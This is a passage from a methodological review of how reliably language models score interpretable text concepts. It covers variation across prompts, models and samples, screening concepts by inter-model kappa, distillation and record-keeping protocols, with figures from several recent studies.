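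The approach comes from generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement that Camuffo and colleagues also draw on. It cannot detect an error that is shared across all models, wordings and scales. For example, if they all produce a higher menu score because a review is cheerful, the analysis counts that error as a real difference between reviews.

### Forty-six thousand calls to find the weak point

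van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, looked for the largest source of variation in a related kind of score. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. To find out what a feature represents, researchers have one language model describe the texts that activate it, and another score how well the description predicts where the feature is active. This resembles concept scoring because a model has to apply a short description to a set of texts.

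The study covered features from two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four ways of scoring a description. The researchers varied the collection of texts, the random sample of example texts from it, the model that wrote the description, and the description's wording. They also compared three autoencoder designs. The experiments took about 46,000 calls. The table shows the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 if a feature keeps its score when a choice changes and close to 0 if it doesn't.

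| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts (4) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Draw of example texts (5) | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Describing model (2) | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording (original and 3 paraphrases) | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

*Results for Pythia-160M. In simulation, the scoring model predicts how active the feature is at each token. In detection, it picks out the texts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the right words are marked. Purity measures whether the texts that activate the feature most also show the concept.*

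For every score except fuzzing, rewording the description had much less effect than changing the texts. One feature had almost identical descriptions in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Averaging only over paraphrases would have missed the main source of variation.

The mean detection score did not reveal how much the top-scoring features changed between draws. It stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws, but the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance.

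van der Ben and colleagues also estimated each choice's share of the variation. For simulation on Pythia-160M, their table attributes 50% to the draw and 2% to the autoencoder design, while their text gives 59% and "less than 7%". The ranking is the same either way. The shares in the table add up to about 100% without the differences between features, so they tell us which choice mattered most but not how reliable the scores were.

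Most experiments changed one thing at a time, so they can't show, for example, whether wording matters more with one describing model than with another. Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and did all the scoring, which may have made wording look less important than it is.

A shorter Stability Check, proposed for routine use, varies one choice, by default the random draw. It treats the scores as unreliable if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5 or if the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. Passing is meant as a minimum condition, not as proof of validity. In a bottleneck, the closest equivalent of the random draw is the choice of training reviews, which affects the weights. We can measure this effect without calling the language model again by refitting the prediction layer on random subsets of the scored reviews.

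The choice of model made the largest difference in Rao and Callison-Burch's (2026) tests of *Autorubric*, an open-source system for scoring text on several criteria. They tested three models on 80 artificial chatbot conversations and six criteria, such as factual accuracy and naturalness. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference labels 60.4% of the time, GPT-5.4 nano 51.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 19.4%. Removing the scored examples or the random ordering of the answers changed these figures by at most 4.6 percentage points. Each set-up ran only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance, but the gaps between models are too large to be explained that way. Language models also differed widely on the one pair of business models that Camuffo and colleagues tested. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the first business model in every run, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it in only 15% of runs.

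### Averaging over wordings

If wording turns out to matter, we can ask the same question in several ways and average the scores. This reduces errors that differ between wordings but not errors that they share. If a single wording has an error variance of σ², and a fraction ρ of it is common to all wordings, the average over n wordings has an error variance of

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

In the earlier example, an error variance of 0.5 shrank the fitted weight from its true value of 0.9 to 0.6. Suppose half of that error is shared and none of it is related to the star rating.

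| Wordings | Error variance | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 | 0.72 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few wordings, and adding more never brings the weight back to 0.9. Camuffo and colleagues recommend three to five wordings. With four, scoring 500 reviews on 30 concepts takes 60,000 calls instead of 15,000, and each new review must also be scored with all four.

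Asking both a question and its opposite can remove some errors that paraphrases share. Suppose a model is 10 percentage points too likely to say yes to any question. Averaging four paraphrases of "Is the menu varied?" leaves this bias in place. If the true figure for a review is 60%, the model gives 70% for "Is the menu varied?" and 50% for "Is the menu limited?" Subtracting the second figure from 100% gives 50%, and averaging that with 70% gives the true 60%. A review that never mentions the menu should get a no to both questions, which places it in the middle of the scale instead of at the bottom. A cheerful tone that makes the menu seem better would still bias the average, because it raises the first figure and lowers the second.

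Wordings can also differ in how much of the scale they use, and the one with the widest spread then has the most influence on the average. Camuffo and colleagues standardize the scores from each wording before averaging, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. In a bottleneck, the mean and standard deviation should come from the training reviews and stay fixed. Otherwise a review's score would depend on which other reviews were scored with it.

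Repeating one prompt and taking the average or majority of the replies, as Fang and colleagues recommend, can add little accuracy or even reduce it. When Rao and Callison-Burch took a majority vote over three or five runs of the same model, accuracy rose by at most 1.1 points for Gemini and fell by 2.0 to 4.1 points for GPT-5.4 nano. A vote across all three models was less accurate than Gemini alone, at 57.1%. Averaging over models, as in the four-call example, helps only if the models are about equally accurate.

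### Screening concepts for agreement

Another approach is to drop concepts that are hard to score consistently. In *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, Wang, Xu and Yang (2026) built a classifier called LLM-assisted Feature Discovery (LFD) on this principle. Its concepts, which they call features, must be clear enough for independent annotators to apply the same way, and must not simply restate the label the classifier predicts.

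LFD gives a language model pairs of fairly similar texts with different labels and prompts it to identify what distinguishes them. The model proposes two kinds of yes/no features. Lexical features are text patterns that ordinary software can search for, such as a final game score. Semantic features come with step-by-step instructions for a reader. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek's chat model then independently apply each feature to the texts. LFD keeps a feature only if the two models agree well enough and the feature improves predictions on texts outside the training data.

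The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

LFD requires a κ of at least 0.70 between two models. If both models find a feature in half the texts, they would agree on 50% of the texts by chance, so they have to agree on at least 85%. If both find it in a tenth of the texts, chance agreement is 82%, so they have to agree on about 95%.

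Wang and colleagues also connect κ to the error rate. Suppose each model gives the wrong answer with probability η, equally often for texts with and without the feature, and the two models' errors are independent. For a feature that half the texts have, the models agree with probability (1 − η)² + η², and κ works out as (1 − 2η)². For rarer or more common features κ is lower, so in general

η ≤ (1 − √κ) / 2

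A κ of 0.70 therefore means that each model is wrong at most 8% of the time. If a classifier used a single feature that half the texts have, errors at that rate would multiply the feature's weight by 1 − 2η, or 0.84, where η is the error rate. These errors can raise the paper's upper limit on the extra prediction error from finite training data by the inverse factor, 1.20. Wang and colleagues describe the calculation as stylized.

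LFD was tested on ten tasks, including news topics, consumer complaints, sarcasm and fake hotel reviews, with 1,000 texts each. Its average accuracy, with both classes given equal weight, was 70.8%, compared with 70.7% for the Text Bottleneck Model, and each system was more accurate on five tasks. A classifier that used uninterpretable text embeddings averaged 78.2%.

Agreement between the two models was much higher for LFD's features, with an average κ of 0.97, than for the Text Bottleneck Model's concepts, which averaged about 0.20 and never reached 0.70. But lexical features inflate LFD's figure, because two runs of the same text search always match. The study also ran the Text Bottleneck Model on GPT-4o mini, which is smaller than the GPT-4 used in the original.

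Two tests used 232 online raters in total. In one, 38 raters judged how much each feature gave away the label, and LFD's features did better on all ten tasks. In the other, 194 raters applied the definitions to 25 texts per feature, with at least three raters for each.

| Task and pair | LFD | Text Bottleneck Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm: two people | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Sarcasm: model and human majority | 0.99 | 0.26 |
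| Science news: two people | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Science news: model and human majority | 0.84 | 0.43 |

*Average κ over each system's features.*

LFD's clearer features have drawbacks. LFD typically used about 22 features where the Text Bottleneck Model used six, and its default classifier is a set of decision trees, which has no single weight for each feature. LFD cost $5–15 and took 3 to 10 hours per dataset, while the Text Bottleneck Model cost $1–2. On sarcasm, LFD's accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 70.5% for the Text Bottleneck Model. Sarcasm depends on tone and context, which are hard to turn into rules that two models apply identically. Similarly, a screen might reject "menu variety" and keep "mentions that a dish was sold out", which is easier to score but covers only part of what a diner means by a limited menu.

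### Models that agree because they share an error

The screen can't catch an error that both models make, such as counting a long list of dishes someone ordered as evidence of a varied menu.

Wang and colleagues checked for shared errors by comparing agreement between models with agreement between people. For the five semantic features in the science news task that had enough human ratings, the average κ was 0.75 between the two models and 0.39 between people. The models agreed more than people did on four of the five. Allowing for shared errors raises the inflation factor from 1.20 to between 1.30 and 1.45.

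Five features are too few for a firm estimate, but the objection clearly has merit. Selection probably explains part of the gap. LFD kept these features because the models agreed on them, and models can agree because they make the same errors as well as because a definition is clear. The Text Bottleneck Model's concepts were not screened for agreement, and they showed no gap on the same task, with a κ of about 0.42 between models and 0.45 between people. Careless human raters could also explain some of the gap, although the study excluded those who failed an attention check or finished in under five minutes.

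A larger gap appears in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), where people and models labelled the same 90 items. Two leading models from different companies agreed with each other at κ = 0.60, while a non-expert and a professional annotation team agreed at κ = 0.17. Every pair of models agreed more closely than any model did with either human annotator. Checking only the models would have suggested fairly good reliability on a question that people could hardly answer consistently. But with human agreement this low, the human labels can't be used to show that the models were wrong. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), which tested older models, κ ranged from 0.32 to 0.70 between models and from 0.34 to 0.44 between models and people.

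Screening concepts by model agreement is better for rejecting them than for approving them. If two capable models disagree often, at least one is frequently wrong or the definition is unclear, and finding this out requires no human labels. If they agree, people still need to score a sample. Having three raters score 25 reviews on 30 concepts takes 2,250 judgments. Even then, a κ of 0.70 between two raters on 25 reviews has a standard error of about 0.14. A sample of that size can reveal a bad concept but is too small to distinguish 0.65 from 0.75.

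### Keeping the same scoring model

A provider can't change or withdraw an open-weight model stored on our own computers. Fang and colleagues point out that local use lets researchers preserve the exact model version, runtime configuration and number of bits used for each weight. It also keeps confidential texts in-house. Running a model locally requires disk space, graphics processors with enough memory, and someone who can maintain the system. On an ordinary computer, a local model can be considerably slower than a commercial service.

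Saving the weights doesn't guarantee identical scores, because batching, caching and hardware can still change the rounding unless the software is deterministic. The archive should therefore also include the program that runs the model and its settings. Even reproducible scores can be inaccurate. Rao and Callison-Burch found a κ of about zero between Llama 3.1 8B and the reference labels, meaning they agreed about as often as expected by chance, so preserving the model would not have made its scores useful.

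The alternative is to train a small model to reproduce the large model's scores (distillation). CB-LLM and the system of Oda and colleagues already score new texts with trained components. At one call per score, scoring 2,000 reviews on 30 concepts takes 60,000 calls to the large model, and scoring new texts then takes none. Training can also remove some noise, because a model trained to minimize squared error learns the average score for similar texts, and random errors in individual scores partly cancel out in that average.

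Systematic errors in a large model's labels don't cancel out, because a small model trained on those labels learns the errors too. *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) used a large model's labels to train a smaller classifier of news topics. Overall, the large model agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. For sport and weather, agreement was above 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, but for economy, business and finance it averaged only 0.43. A classifier trained on those labels has little chance of learning that category properly.

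*Interpretability from the Ground Up* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for named features in the automated scoring of students' science and reading answers. A distilled Llama model agreed closely with human labels of the features in every subject area, while some other models did only moderately well on literature. The human raters agreed with each other at between 0.667 and 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, so the definitions were already reasonably clear.

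Unlike a prompted bottleneck, a distilled model usually gives no quotations or reasons that a person could check, and changing a definition means scoring the examples and training the model again. The small model may also learn a shortcut. If most restaurants with good food also have varied menus, it could score the menu partly from praise of the food and still match the large model on most reviews. Testing it on reviews where food quality and menu variety differ, such as great food with a short menu, would reveal this. Lexical features like LFD's avoid both problems, because anyone can read the search pattern and it gives the same answer every time.

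### Two reporting protocols

Good records cost very little. If each reply takes up 2 kilobytes, 15,000 replies need 30 megabytes. For menu variety, the records should include:

| Record | Contents | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Everything sent, including examples and the order of answers | Lets others ask exactly the same question |
| Answer map | The number for each answer, and the rule for invalid replies | Lets others recalculate the scores |
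| Model | The snapshot requested and the name returned | Can reveal a redirected request |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning level, seed and length limit, plus hardware and software for a local model | Separates a changed setting from a changed model |
| Date and time | One entry per call | Allows comparison with incident reports |
| Raw reply | The full text, and token probabilities if available | Separates a real "uncertain" from a formatting error |

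The variance-aware protocol by Camuffo and colleagues and the methodological guide by Fang and colleagues cover most of this list but differ in emphasis. The protocol focuses on measuring instability. For a single label, it suggests at least three wordings with ten runs each on one model, and preferably three to five wordings with 20 runs each on two models. That is 30 to 200 calls per text and concept, or 450,000 to 3 million calls for 500 reviews and 30 concepts. Few projects will do that for the whole dataset, and the protocol doesn't require it. It uses the repeated runs to estimate the variation, and allows a single run at temperature zero for the final scores once the rules for combining answers are fixed. Limiting the repeated runs to a sample of 60 reviews lowers the minimum to 54,000 calls.

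The guide focuses more on keeping records that let others retrace the work. It recommends logging every version of the prompt, not just the final one, keeping code and prompts under version control, and archiving them with a service such as Zenodo. It also advises researchers to remove any personal or copyrighted material from the logs before publication. The guide's sample program saves the prompt, settings, score and reasoning. A bottleneck should also save the raw reply and the model name that the service returns, which the sample program omits.

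Fang and colleagues recommend a temperature of 0 to 0.3 for classification, which makes answers more consistent. Camuffo and colleagues use a temperature of about 1 when they estimate variation, because a low temperature hides how close the model was to giving another answer. Both are reasonable for their purpose, but frequent identical answers at temperature zero shouldn't count as evidence that a concept is easy to score.

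The protocol and the guide both aim to stop researchers from trying many prompts and reporting the most convenient result. Researchers following the protocol fix the rules for combining answers in advance, while those following the guide choose a prompt on one set of human-labelled texts and evaluate it on another. In a concept bottleneck model, the prompt that gives the best predictions of star ratings may also produce the scores that leak the most information about those ratings.

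When models disagree, the protocol suggests the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates the true labels and each model's error rates together and gives more weight to models that seem reliable. The standard version assumes that the models' errors are independent. If two of three models share an error, the method may treat those two as reliable and give less weight to the model that was right.

### Saved scores and new measurements

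If the scores are saved, anyone can repeat a bottleneck's analysis after the scoring model is no longer available. They can also try a different penalty, drop a concept or correct the weights with human labels. However, reusing saved scores does not show whether the model would produce the same scores again.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) shows that labelling the same data again can give a different result from re-analysing the existing labels. Claude Opus 4.5 originally labelled a set of research claims, and 53.5% came out as overclaims. Re-analysing those labels would give 53.5% every time, but when the same model labelled the claims again through an automated program with a fixed prompt, 41.9% came out as overclaims. The change of procedure may explain much of the gap, so the gap doesn't measure how much the model varies from run to run. Still, it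 shows that naming the model and publishing its labels isn't enough for others to obtain the same labels.

New scores can also fail to match the original ones for a good reason, such as a clearer definition or a better model. Saved raw replies help us find the cause, because we can compare the old and new answers review by review. Repeating the measurement is easiest before publication, while the original model is still available. Rescoring 50 random reviews on all 30 concepts takes 1,500 calls, a tenth of the original number. Publishing both sets of scores shows later researchers how much disagreement to expect.
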